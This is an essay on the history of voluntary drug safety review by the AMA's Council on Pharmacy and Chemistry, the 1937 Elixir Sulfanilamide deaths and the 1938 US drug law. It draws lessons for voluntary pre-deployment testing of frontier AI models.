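# The track record of voluntary product safety testing before it became mandatory, and what it says about frontier AI testing

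## What voluntary testing means and how to judge its record

Voluntary product safety testing is testing that a maker does, or lets someone else do, without being legally required to. In the United States, testing was once voluntary for many dangerous goods. Before 1938 a company could sell a new medicine without first showing a regulator that it was safe, and before 1966 no federal law required carmakers to fit seat belts. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have worked under a broadly similar arrangement since 2023. Under voluntary agreements, several of them let government institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release. The longer record of the older products can show whether makers tested when they were free not to, and what ended that freedom.

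### Four situations

The phrase "voluntary testing" covers practices that differ a good deal. Some makers do no testing, and their first customers find the faults. Others test privately and choose how much to tell outsiders. Private testing is hard to distinguish from no testing from the outside, and it leaves the firm to decide what to do about a bad result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which draws lessons for AI from older industries, argues for having independent parties verify what companies claim. It cites the energy industry, whose internal documents recorded the risks of climate change.

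A voluntary regime is more organised. Makers submit their products to an outside body for testing or review, often against a written standard, though no law requires it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites a familiar example, the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories, to show that companies can choose to pay for certification if buyers avoid uncertified products. A maker or product that stays outside such a regime is a holdout. Under mandatory testing, staying outside is illegal. US rules, for instance, require independent testing of children's products and back the requirement with penalties, import checks and a recall system.

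A voluntary test can be independent, and testing under a strict voluntary scheme can be more rigorous than under a lax law. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish assessment by the maker (first-party), by someone with an interest in using the product (second-party) and by a body independent of both (third-party). Energy Star, the US government's energy-efficiency label, is voluntary but relies on third-party certifiers. A mandatory rule may accept the maker's own declaration, which Carnahan and Phelps describe as the usual choice where a faulty product would do little damage, or where there are penalties and ways to remove it from the market.

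Governments also take part to very different degrees. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sorts voluntary approaches in environmental policy by how involved the government is. Firms may make a commitment on their own, join a public scheme, or negotiate an agreement with the authorities.

### Before the sale and after it

Pre-market testing happens before a product goes on sale. For AI, it is usually called pre-deployment evaluation and covers tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards. A recall withdraws or repairs a product that people have already bought. Testing and recalls can work together, as they do for children's products, but a good recall system does not show that anyone tested the products beforehand. Recalls also come too late to prevent some harms, such as those from a medicine that a patient has already swallowed.

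People also confuse notification with approval. Notification requires a maker to tell an authority about a product, while pre-market approval bars the sale until the authority has cleared it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses terms for medical devices that don't match this distinction. Its *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that a high-risk device needs "premarket approval", while a low- or moderate-risk device that resembles one already lawfully on the market goes through "premarket notification". Even under premarket notification, the FDA must find the new device substantially equivalent to the old one before clearing it.

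FDA clearance of a medical device is not approval, and US rules treat any suggestion otherwise as misbranding. The law firm Goodwin (2022) found four FDA warning letters since 2017 that cited this rule, many of them over straightforward violations such as a website calling a cleared device "FDA approved". Similarly, under a voluntary regime, a maker that has shown its product to a government laboratory has not obtained the government's permission to sell it.

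### Six measures

Comparing a medicine from the 1920s with a language model from the 2020s requires common measures. The nearest precedent is *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), in which the RSPB, a bird-conservation charity, scored 161 British and foreign voluntary schemes on how many firms took part, how ambitious the targets were and how far the schemes met them. Each score was 0, 0.5 or 1, and one of the RSPB's two summary figures multiplied the scores, so a zero on any measure made the result zero. Multiplying is sound because an ambitious target that every participant meets achieves little if hardly any firms take part.

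The results were poor, with about 82% of the schemes getting the lowest score on at least one measure. They call for some caution because the charity campaigns for environmental law and fewer than a fifth of the schemes had enough data for all three scores. But the OECD, which has no such cause to promote, had already concluded in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches is "often questionable".

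Product testing needs a somewhat longer list:

1. What share of makers, and of products, did the regime cover?
2. How demanding were the tests?
3. Who ran them?
4. Did anyone publish the results?
5. Did a bad result stop a sale?
6. What happened with holdouts?

Measuring coverage takes two numbers because a firm can join a regime and submit only some of its products. A regime may also include most of an industry's firms but not the one with the largest sales, or include that firm but few of the others. In AI, Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that participation in outside assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers.

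How demanding a test is depends partly on whether it covers the right hazard. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers only the electrical safety of the cord. It gives no assurance about the heating element, however strictly the laboratory applies it. A programme can also set targets that participants already meet. In *A critical interrogation of the legitimacy of commercial actors* (2025), a study of food-policy partnerships between government and industry, one interviewee described a very large food retailer that announced targets for sodium, sugar and fats after it had already met them. Ambition was also the weakest point in the RSPB exercise. Of the schemes assessed on it, 78% scored poorly, compared with 57% for uptake.

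Who does the testing matters, because even an outside tester may need the maker's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues note that AI evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Publishing an account of the tests partly addresses this problem by letting people with no stake in the arrangement check the work, but only if the account is detailed enough. System cards, the reports that AI developers publish on a model's tests and risks, often omit details of method and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators.

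The fifth measure requires a precise definition of testing. In the vocabulary that Carnahan and Phelps use, testing produces information about a product, and a separate step, attestation, states that the product meets a requirement. Neither step keeps a failed product off the shelf. In a voluntary regime, that depends on something else, perhaps a withheld seal, a retailer's refusal to sell the product, or only the maker's conscience. A repair before sale counts as a real effect, and Brundage and colleagues report that testing by CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, found problems that developers fixed before release. A regime meets a harder standard if a bad result has ever held up a product that its maker badly wanted to sell.

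Buyers may shun holdouts, or nothing may happen to them. The state can also pressure them with a regulatory threat, meaning a credible prospect of binding rules if voluntary action falls short. Among schemes that ran under such a threat or alongside other policies, 34% scored medium or better on every measure that the RSPB could assess, compared with 8% of all other schemes. The comparison is rough, because the other schemes included some for which the charity had no information about threats, but the gap is large.

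### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a market contains 100 products with equal sales. Makers submit 90 of them for testing, and 1% of those still cause harm. The makers of the other 10 skip the tests, and 10% of those cause harm.

| | Products | Chance of harm | Expected harmful products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 90 | 1% | 0.9 |
| Untested | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
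| Whole market | 100 | | 1.9 |

Holdouts have a tenth of the market but cause just over half of the harm (1.0 out of 1.9, or about 53%), because their products are ten times as dangerous as tested products, which outnumber them nine to one. In general, holdouts cause more than half of the harm whenever the first ratio is larger than the second.

The regime in the example may still be a success. If all 100 products would have carried a 10% risk without it, testing has cut the expected number of harmful products from 10 to 1.9. The arithmetic does affect where the next improvement should come from. Putting the 10 holdouts through the existing, imperfect test would cut the total to 1.0, the same as a perfect test that removed every danger from the 90 tested products.

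In a real market, unlike in the example, the 10% and the 1% may differ because of the tests or because careful makers volunteered and careless ones did not. In the second case, forcing the holdouts through the same test might help less than the table implies. The opposite can also happen, if firms with poor records join a programme to improve their reputations.

Holdouts also affect the firms that take part. Brundage and colleagues warn that selective participation puts responsible developers at a disadvantage, since they bear the burden of scrutiny, while the public remains exposed to the industry's "weakest links". Distrust can also spread from one company to others, as they note it did after the Chinese milk scandal of 2008. Participants therefore have a commercial reason to want their competitors tested, and sometimes to want a law requiring it.

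### Two limits on the evidence

Most of the best-known cases of voluntary testing ended in a law. Brundage and colleagues observe that many industries came under rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. One of their examples is the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, a drug poisoning that killed over 100 people and preceded mandatory approval. A history built from such cases over-represents failure, because voluntary testing that worked caused no scandal and gave few people a reason to write about it.

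Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases picked without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed every time. Adding voluntary arrangements that lasted, such as those for genetically modified crops and automatic emergency braking in the United States, reduces the problem for product testing but does not remove it, because anyone who picks those cases also knows how they turned out.

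A law also does not always mean that voluntary action had failed. Aviation industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification compulsory, because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal action on safety.

The other limit is that no one can observe what would have happened without the law. American road deaths fell from 5.50 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1966, the year of the first federal car-safety law, to 1.08 in 2014. In The Nation, the safety campaigner Clarence Ditlow estimated that 3.5 million lives had been saved, and credited traffic laws, better roads and consumer demand along with vehicle standards. His estimate depends on the rate otherwise staying at 5.50 for half a century. The Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) shows that the rate had already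 fallen from 21.02 in 1923 to 4.92 in 1961, before rising slightly.

If the old decline had instead resumed in 1966 at its 1923–1961 pace of a little under 4% a year, the death rate would have fallen to about 0.88 by 2014, lower than the actual figure. At the 1923–1966 pace of about 3% a year, it would have fallen to about 1.23, which is higher than the actual figure. Moving the end of the trend period by five years therefore changes whether the post-1966 measures appear to have helped at all. Neither projection is a serious forecast, since death rates do not fall by themselves.

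More careful statistics have not settled the matter. In a 1975 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without car safety rules and found that the rules had saved no drivers' lives on net, apparently because safer cars encouraged riskier driving. In an interview with Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the work "primitive" but still believes that people partly offset safety rules by changing their behaviour.

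Voluntary programmes have the same gap in their evidence, and in their case it tends to make them look better than they are. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2002) argues that poor data and self-selection have led people to overstate what such programmes achieve. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency ran Performance Track, a scheme for companies with good environmental records, but never collected data on trends among non-members. Coglianese points out in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the agency therefore could not show that members made any improvement they would not have made anyway.

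One partial remedy is to check whether participants were already taking each action before they joined. *Getting England to be more physically active* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) did this for the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a set of voluntary pledges that the British government launched in 2011. Pairs of researchers read each organisation's plans for promoting exercise and judged whether the Deal had prompted the actions listed. They attributed 15% of the actions to the Deal, but the true share may well be lower because they took the organisations' statements at face value. For product testing, the equivalent check is whether a maker was already running the test before it joined the regime.

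## The American Medical Association's drug approvals, 1905 to 1955

In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a voluntary system for judging medicines, which its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry ran for fifty years. Congress passed its first general drug law, the Food and Drugs Act, in 1906. The Act banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines from interstate trade but left safety testing voluntary.

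The Council dealt with proprietary medicines, which were branded products that companies promoted to doctors for prescription. Many were mixtures of older drugs. *Letter from Chicago* (Simmons, 1905) announced the Council's fifteen members. They included George Simmons, who edited the AMA's Journal, and Harvey Wiley and Lyman Kebler, who were senior chemists in the federal government.

### From submission to the annual book

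A maker that wanted approval asked the Council to examine its product and disclosed the ingredients and their amounts for publication. It usually also had to supply a method chemists could use to confirm the composition, though it could normally keep its manufacturing process secret. The examination was free. In the 1930s Morris Fishbein, who had succeeded Simmons as editor, explained in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* that the AMA paid for it with income from its publications.

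The Council compared the product, its label and its advertising with ten rules, which its secretary, Puckner, set out for doctors in *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future* (1919).

| Rule | What the maker had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclose the composition and supply a way to verify it |
| 3 and 4 | Avoid advertising to the public, directly or indirectly, unless the Council thought this safe |
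| 5 | Tell the truth about the product's origin |
| 6 | Make no exaggerated or misleading claims about its effects |
| 7 | State the amounts of poisonous ingredients on the label |
| 8 | Use a name that neither misled nor suggested a medical use |
| 9 | Declare any patent |
| 10 | Sell nothing useless, irrational or harmful to the public interest |

If the Council had objections, it told the maker before it decided. Puckner pointed out that a company could correct any fault, for instance by toning down a claim, unless the product was worthless or its formula irrational. An accepted product went into *New and Nonofficial Remedies*, an annual book for doctors, and the maker could advertise it in the AMA's Journal. Advertisers also received a Seal of Acceptance. Acceptance usually lasted three years, after which the Council examined the product again. *Time* reported that the Council dropped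 several ergot preparations from its list because it believed they contained chemicals produced by decay.

When a maker could not or would not comply, the Council wrote a report for publication in the Journal. It also examined the more important or heavily promoted medicines that nobody had submitted, so a company could not escape a published review by declining to apply. Few voluntary regimes publish reviews of products whose makers decline to take part.

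### What the Council tested and what it took on trust

The laboratory's main job was to check composition. The Council's chemists reported in June 1905 that they had bought sealed packages of headache and pain remedies in several cities, and that at least two chemists had examined each product. Companies had presented some of these remedies as distinct chemical compounds, but all of them were mixtures consisting mainly of acetanilid, a cheap drug. The brand Orangeine was at least 43% acetanilid, and Antikamnia 68%.

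Other judgements came largely from reading. In 1914 the Council refused a laxative called Agar-lac. The published formula listed 4½ grains of "agar-agar with lactic ferments" and half a grain of phenolphthalein, a laxative drug. An expert working for the Council found only a few of the expected bacteria and at least two other kinds. The remaining objections needed no laboratory:

- The maker had not declared how much agar the product contained or which ferment it used.
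- The name appeared in the glass of the bottle, where patients would see it and might start treating themselves.
- The advertising credited the agar with effects that would mostly come from the phenolphthalein, which the name left out.
- The Council considered the combination unscientific.

The Council relied heavily on a drug's maker for evidence that the drug worked. Rule 10 required the company to justify any mixture of active ingredients, and the Council judged the justification. Puckner acknowledged that existing knowledge of proprietary drugs was "one sided", because it came from studies that drug companies had carried out or instigated. The AMA paid for some independent research, including work on strychnine in heart disease, and in 1919 the Council was planning a larger study of synthetic drugs.

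None of the ten rules, as Puckner outlined them, called for a test of toxicity. The Council could reject a formula it thought dangerous, but it mainly checked whether makers told doctors the truth. It also reviewed many products already on sale, so its work was only partly pre-market testing.

### Advertising as a means of enforcement

The Council could keep a medicine out of the AMA's Journal, though it could not take it off the market. CSTS's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, an exhibition by a University of Alabama centre that studies tobacco, describes the Journal as the most widely circulated medical journal of the era. Companies selling prescription medicines had to persuade doctors, and the Journal was the easiest way to reach many of them at once. Simmons announced that the same standard would apply to medicines mentioned in the Journal's articles,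 so a refused product also stood to lose free publicity. Rules 3 and 4 added to the pressure, because a maker that gave up advertising to the public depended more on medical journals.

In 1907 the AMA tried to extend the ban when its annual convention asked the country's other medical journals to refuse advertisements for nonofficial remedies that the Council had not passed. The journal of the Michigan State Medical Society adopted similar rules, but *Inconsistency, Thou Art—A State Medical Journal* (1907) accused it of continuing to profit from such advertising. A hostile editorial, *After All, What?!* (1910), complained that many manufacturers thought they had to "stand in" with the AMA to avoid being put out of business. A critic had reason to exaggerate the AMA's power, but the complaint suggests that the sanction hurt manufacturers.

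Some evidence suggests that makers changed their behaviour. Puckner recalled that when the Council began, companies commonly published formulas that a chemist could see at a glance were impossible. By 1919 few companies tried to sell medicines whose composition was openly kept secret, and the Council had to refuse fewer products for listing diseases on the label. He thought a 1912 amendment to federal law, which made companies answerable for fraudulent medical claims on labels, might explain the change. He also described a newer trick of publishing a formula that was accurate as far as it went but did not reveal what the medicine contained.

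Figures on coverage are scarce, and the most detailed early count comes from an opponent. *Look for the Union Label* (1907), an article from the journal Clinical Medicine, counted about 250 approved preparations. Only 59 were American, and one company accounted for 23 of those. Eight well-known American firms, including Eli Lilly, John Wyeth and the Abbott Alkaloidal Company, had no approved products. The count does not separate firms that had failed from firms that had never applied. Puckner's 1919 account gives no totals for submissions or refusals, so an acceptance rate cannot be calculated from it.

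### The objections of 1905 to 1908

The same article accused the AMA of trying to "trade-unionize" medicine by demanding a union label on every drug. It noted that the Council had originally promised that a product's absence from the book would not count against it. Yet in March 1907 the California State Journal of Medicine was telling doctors to regard any unlisted preparation with suspicion. Clinical Medicine called this a boycott of companies that refused to submit, and added that none of the Council's fifteen members was a practising physician.

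Medical Brief made a broader case in *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908). It blamed the 1907 resolution on the "bureau" that controlled the AMA, and supposed that ordinary members had approved it without much thought. It argued that the Council had passed very few products and that the rest could not all be bad. It also objected that the Council had rejected remedies that thousands of doctors used and trusted, yet seemed to have no means of trying medicines on patients. Medical Brief wanted the profession at large to sort good drugs from bad by experience, a process it compared to natural selection.

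*The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry* (1907) shared that faith in experience and objected to "self-constituted censors". It also defended its journal's income, arguing that the AMA's Journal could survive on subscriptions and a few respectable advertisements, while an independent journal that obeyed the Council might go out of business.

They could also point to hypocrisy. In *The Abolition of Secret Remedies* (1905), an editor reprinted an Ohio journal's praise for the Council and added that the AMA's Journal was still advertising secret remedies. Simmons had said he would drop the advertisements when their contracts expired. The editor asked why he had ever signed the contracts.

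In his 1919 account, Puckner partly answered the argument from experience. His best example was Venarsen, an arsenic medicine that doctors injected into patients' veins. Its maker described it only vaguely, and some doctors took it for something like salvarsan, the first arsenic drug of that type. Venarsen contained sodium cacodylate, a form of arsenic that Puckner called notoriously inactive. Doctors who did not know what they were injecting could not easily learn from the results. Puckner also thought little of testimonials, and wrote that it was often embarrassing to reject the word of a well-meaning but "all-too-kind-hearted doctor".

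The critics were right that clinical testing was inadequate. Scattered impressions from practice could not establish whether a drug worked, and neither could chemical analysis, which showed only what the drug contained.

Puckner did not disown the boycott. He advised doctors to look up a salesman's product in the book and, if it was missing, to ask the salesman why. But he admitted that some excluded products might have "distinct therapeutic value" and had been left out only because their makers would not follow the rules. So the critics were right that a medicine missing from the book was not necessarily worthless.

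As for rule by a small group, the AMA's trustees had created the Council by resolution, and Simmons, a Council member, was also the Association's general secretary and the editor of its journal. But the Council had no power over what doctors prescribed. Puckner wrote that the value of its investigations depended entirely on how many physicians read and acted on them.

### Medicines beyond the Council's reach

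That dependence on readers was a serious weakness. The Ohio journal noted in 1905 that, more than three months after the acetanilid report appeared, hardly any other medical journal had mentioned it. In 1919 Puckner observed that the Council published its objections to a product once, while the manufacturer repeated its praise in company magazines, leaflets and salesmen's visits until doctors forgot the objections. He estimated that companies spent thousands of dollars promoting harmful or wasteful preparations for every dollar spent on rational medicine. Some companies also sold good ordinary pills and tinctures, which led doctors to trust their more dubious brands.

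The Council had even less influence over "patent medicines", whose ingredients were usually secret, because companies sold them directly to the public and did not need a medical journal to find customers. The AMA set up a separate Bureau of Investigation to expose these medicines, using the same laboratory to find out what they contained, but the Bureau had no other power over them. Fishbein explained that the federal Food and Drugs Act covered what a company printed on the package but not its advertising elsewhere.

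The problem persisted when modern drugs went on sale to the public. Time's *Incomplete Evidence* reported the Council's announcement that it was not convinced by claims that antihistamines could cure the common cold, and its warning that the drugs could make people fall asleep while driving. Meanwhile, manufacturers were selling them in large quantities.

### The growing value of the advertisements

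The AMA enforced its standards by turning down advertising money, and the amount at stake grew much larger over time. *Rockefeller, the Flexner Report, and the American Medical Association*, a historical review concerned mainly with homeopathy, reports that the Journal earned only $34,000 from advertising in 1899. In 1963, eight years after the approvals ended, the AMA took in $10.1 million from advertisements in its twelve scientific journals and its magazine for the public, according to Ruge's *Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising*. Inflation and the larger number of publications explain only part of the increase.

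Simmons had distrusted income from drug advertising, and compared working with drug advertisers to Faust's bargain with the devil. According to the Alabama exhibition, which draws on the historian Peter Swenson, drug advertising paid for a growing share of the AMA's operating expenses after Fishbein took over in 1924, and Fishbein cultivated close ties with company executives. Even a protective rule could bring in revenue. The AMA's Committee on Foods required makers of infant formula to advertise only to doctors, and formula became one of the most heavily advertised products in the Journal.

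The Journal also carried cigarette advertisements for more than 25 years, some of which claimed reduced health risks. When the AMA stopped running them, Time's *Out with the Weed* estimated the loss at about $115,000 a year and reported almost 100 pages of advertising in a single issue.

The American Medical Association had a conflict of interest because it paid for the Council's reviews and earned more when more products passed. This does not establish that the Council ever approved a bad drug for money, and its removal of the ergot preparations shows that it was willing to act against products it had accepted. But outsiders had no simple way to check whether the conflict affected its decisions.

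### The end of the Seal in 1955

From 1938 to 1955, the Council worked alongside mandatory federal approval, which followed the sulfanilamide poisoning that the AMA's laboratory had helped to investigate. The FDA required evidence of safety, while the Council also judged whether a company's claims for a drug were justified.

The AMA ended the programme and its Seal of Acceptance in 1955. *Time Line*, the FDA's chronology of drug regulation, records the date without a reason. The Council's own leaders had long regarded the programme partly as a substitute for missing laws. Puckner thought the Council could safely disband if the law forced companies to use descriptive names, and Fishbein hoped that new legislation would give consumers the protection they needed. But the 1938 law cannot fully explain the decision, because it did not cover effectiveness. Two other motives are plausible but undocumented.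 The AMA had a financial reason to stop turning products away, because their advertising was valuable, and the many new drugs that appeared after the Second World War would have made thorough review harder.

After 1955 the FDA continued to judge safety, but individual doctors were left to judge whether most drugs worked. Penicillin and other antibiotics were exceptions, because the FDA also certified their effectiveness. Doctors got much of their information from the drug companies. A 1959 survey for the AMA, cited by Ruge, found that journal advertisements were among doctors' largest sources of information about new drugs. The Federal Trade Commission, which policed advertising, had little power over advertisements aimed only at doctors, on the theory that doctors could evaluate the claims themselves.

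The AMA defended this arrangement when Congress moved to change it. Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform* quotes the chairman of the AMA's trustees arguing that only the physician knew enough to decide whether a drug would work for a particular patient. By then Austin Smith, a former editor of the AMA's Journal, was president of the drug manufacturers' association. Congress nevertheless passed a law in 1962 that made companies prove to the FDA that their drugs worked and gave the agency control over prescription drug advertising. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess the effectiveness of some 4,000 drugs that the agency had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone.

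## Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

While the AMA's Council judged the medicines that companies chose to send it, federal law did not ban dangerous ones. Cavers noted in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that under the 1906 Food and Drugs Act, the government could not stop the sale of a drug, however deadly, if the drug met its own standard of potency and its label broke no rule. Cavers was a law professor who had helped draft the first bill to replace the 1906 Act.

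The 1906 Act treated a food as adulterated if it contained a poisonous ingredient. Congress could not simply extend that rule to medicines, because many useful drugs are poisonous in large doses. Drug makers had to declare alcohol, opiates and a few other listed substances on the label, but could leave out other ingredients.

In 1933 the FDA put together an exhibition of harmful and deceptive products that the law allowed. *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, mentions Radithor, a tonic containing radium, and Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy. Banbar was an extract of horsetail, a harmless weed, but Cavers pointed out that it would kill a diabetic who took it instead of insulin. The government prosecuted Banbar's maker over the claims on the label and lost.

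### Vaccines and antitoxins, licensed from 1902

Vaccines and antitoxins came under a much stricter law. In 1901 thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after receiving diphtheria antitoxin made from the blood of an infected horse. The city's health department had produced the serum and, after running out of older stock, released it without testing it on guinea pigs. That autumn about 80 people in Camden, New Jersey, developed tetanus after smallpox vaccination, and 11 died. Almost all the vaccine came from one company, H. K. Mulford, but the local health board blamed infection of the vaccination wounds, and nobody established the cause.

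Congress responded with the Biologics Control Act of 1902. The FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002) explains that producers needed an annual licence, had to submit to inspections and had to put an expiry date on labels. From 1906 they also had to test every batch of smallpox vaccine for contamination. Some medicines were therefore subject to compulsory pre-market testing three decades before most others.

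Established producers appear to have wanted this law. After the deaths, more cities and states were considering making their own vaccines, which could have destroyed the commercial trade. Federal licences could restore confidence, and strict standards would also hurt small competitors. A few weeks after the law passed, the drug company Parke-Davis wrote to the federal health service that the regulations "cannot be too stringent for us". Inspectors initially recommended refusing licences to four of the first ten plants they visited, and several firms closed rather than face inspection.

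The evidence that producers were behind the bill is circumstantial, because the health service's papers on it are missing from the archives. But Congress passed it in under three months without hearings, debate or a recorded vote. Until 1906, some of the same senators held up the general food and drug bill, which some in industry opposed. Makers of ordinary medicines had less reason to ask for licences, since no city was proposing to manufacture their products.

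### A new solvent for a proven drug

Sulfanilamide was one of the first effective drugs against bacterial infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid version. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article for the FDA's magazine, the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity.

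A few simple animal experiments would have revealed the danger, as would a search of the medical journals, which had already published evidence that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The law required neither check, though both would have cost little. Massengill had a laboratory and a procedure for checking new products, but the procedure covered only qualities a customer would notice.

EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* dates the first shipments to 4 September 1937. Massengill sent out 633 commercial lots and about 671 samples for doctors, with labels that named only one ingredient, sulfanilamide.

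On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the AMA and asked what was in the elixir. According to Appalachian History (2019), the AMA replied that it knew of no products from the manufacturer and had never approved a liquid sulfanilamide. It telegraphed the company's owner, Samuel Massengill, who disclosed the formula but asked the AMA to keep it strictly confidential. He suggested that patients might have mixed the elixir with other drugs, and reluctantly admitted that the company had done no toxicity tests. The AMA's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the AMA warned the public through newspapers and radio.

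### Outside the Council's system

Massengill had never submitted the elixir to the Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry for voluntary review. A review might not have caught the danger, because the Council's rules did not require toxicity tests. But the rules did require makers to disclose their ingredients for publication, which Massengill was still trying to avoid after patients had died. With the ingredients disclosed, a reviewer could have looked up the solvent.

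Massengill did not need to advertise in the AMA's Journal because it had 200 salesmen and could send samples directly to doctors. Doctors were free to rely on a drug maker's name. A. S. Calhoun, a doctor who lost six patients, wrote that he had prescribed the elixir on the recommendation of "a great and reputable pharmaceutical firm".

Sulfanilamide had no patent, and other companies also sold it. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP) reports that most of these products had the approval of the American Pharmaceutical Association, but calls the approval mostly a formality. Articles in medical journals had warned about the drug's possible dangers, and the FDA surveyed its manufacturers in the summer of 1937, but an outline for regulating it came too late. The warnings were also about the drug itself, while the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide was the solvent.

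### Recovering the elixir

The FDA heard about the deaths on 14 October from a doctor in New York, three days after the AMA did. By the time its inspectors reached Massengill's offices, the company had already sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. At the FDA's insistence, the company sent a second set of telegrams warning that the product "may be dangerous to life."

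The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search, and state and local officials joined them. They started with the company's shipping records and then traced its salesmen. One salesman gave the necessary information only after Texas authorities jailed him. Investigators checked 20,000 sales slips at one business. Some druggists had sold the elixir without a prescription to people whose names they did not know. In East St. Louis, Illinois, one of the few clues to a patient's identity was "Betty Jane, 9 months old".

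Ballentine also describes doctors and druggists who misled the inspectors, perhaps because they feared blame. A South Carolina doctor said he had given the medicine to five people and none had died, but four of his patients were dead. An inspector found a bottle with the doctor's label on a fresh grave, where the family had left it according to local custom. A Georgia druggist mentioned only one customer, who had taken six ounces and was well, although two others had bought the elixir and died.

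The searchers eventually recovered 234 gallons and 1 pint of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made and distributed, or almost 98%. Counts of the deaths caused by the rest vary slightly. The FDA gives 107, as does *Drugs that will take little lives* (Gaw, 2015). *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) gives 105. The lower figure is preferable because *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, breaks it down into 71 adults and 34 children. The breakdown also contradicts the common claim, which Gaw repeats, that most victims were children.

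If patients drank everything that the searchers failed to recover, a little under six gallons killed 105 people, or about 18 per gallon. At that rate, the whole batch would have killed about 4,300. Jack Fisher, a surgeon writing for the advocacy group ACSH, cites a similar estimate of up to 4,000. The recall therefore probably saved thousands of lives, although it could not help patients who had already taken a fatal dose.

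Fisher argues that the FDA has taken too much of the credit and that the AMA acted first, and the dates support the second claim. The AMA was better placed than the government to identify the poison because doctors already wrote to it about drugs. But it had no power to seize bottles and nothing like the FDA's field staff for finding them, so the government was better placed to recover them.

The FDA made 25 seizures of Massengill's product for misbranding, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal basis for seizing it. Gaw reports that the misbranding charge led to fines totalling $26,100, or about $250 for each death. Samuel Massengill expressed regret but said he did not feel "that there was any responsibility on our part".

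### What the 1938 Act required

President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. The Act prohibited drugs that were dangerous when used as the label directed, and required labels to carry adequate directions and warnings. It also created a separate procedure for new drugs, meaning those that experts did not yet generally recognise as safe for their labelled use.

Before selling a new drug, a company had to send the government an application containing:

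- full reports of its safety investigations
- the drug's ingredients and composition
- a description of how the company made it and controlled its quality
- the proposed labelling, with samples of the drug if the government wanted them

If the government did nothing, the application took effect after 60 days and the company could start selling. Officials could extend the period to 180 days from filing if they needed more time. After a hearing, they could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, if the manufacturing methods were unreliable, or if there was too little information to judge. A company could challenge a refusal in court. The government could suspend an application if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe.

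The 1938 system was closer to notification with a power of veto than to pre-market approval, the term used in the FDA's official history. If slow or understaffed officials missed the deadline to object, the company could sell the drug. Still, the company now had to produce evidence of safety before the sale, and Massengill's check of flavour and fragrance would not have met that requirement.

The Act left testing largely to the companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes in an analysis that in practice no one, including the FDA, supervised the tests, even those on people. The institute adds that the FDA gave some weight to effectiveness, although the Act mentioned only safety. Officials could hardly judge a risky drug such as insulin without considering its benefit to the patient.

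### How far the deaths caused the law

In many histories of regulation, a disaster angers the public and politicians respond with a law. Carpenter and Sin describe this account as common among scholars and call it the "tragedy narrative" in their 2007 study of the 1938 Act, *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*. They contrast it with capture theory, which explains regulation by the influence of the industries it covers. The 1902 law gives some support to both accounts, because children had died and the large producers stood to gain.

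According to the official FDA history, the bill that became the 1938 law stalled for five years until public outcry over the elixir tragedy pushed it through Congress. The dates Cavers records do not fit this account neatly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1933 | Senator Royal Copeland, a doctor, introduces the first bill |
| May 1935 | The Senate passes a version |
| June 1936 | The House passes its own version, but the two chambers fail to agree on who should police advertising |
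| March 1937 | The Senate passes another version, and the House takes no action that year |
| September and October 1937 | Patients die after taking the elixir |
| March 1938 | The Senate accepts a separate bill that leaves drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission |
| May 1938 | The Senate passes Copeland's separate bill on new drugs |
| June 1938 | Both chambers agree on the final Act, which includes a new-drug section |

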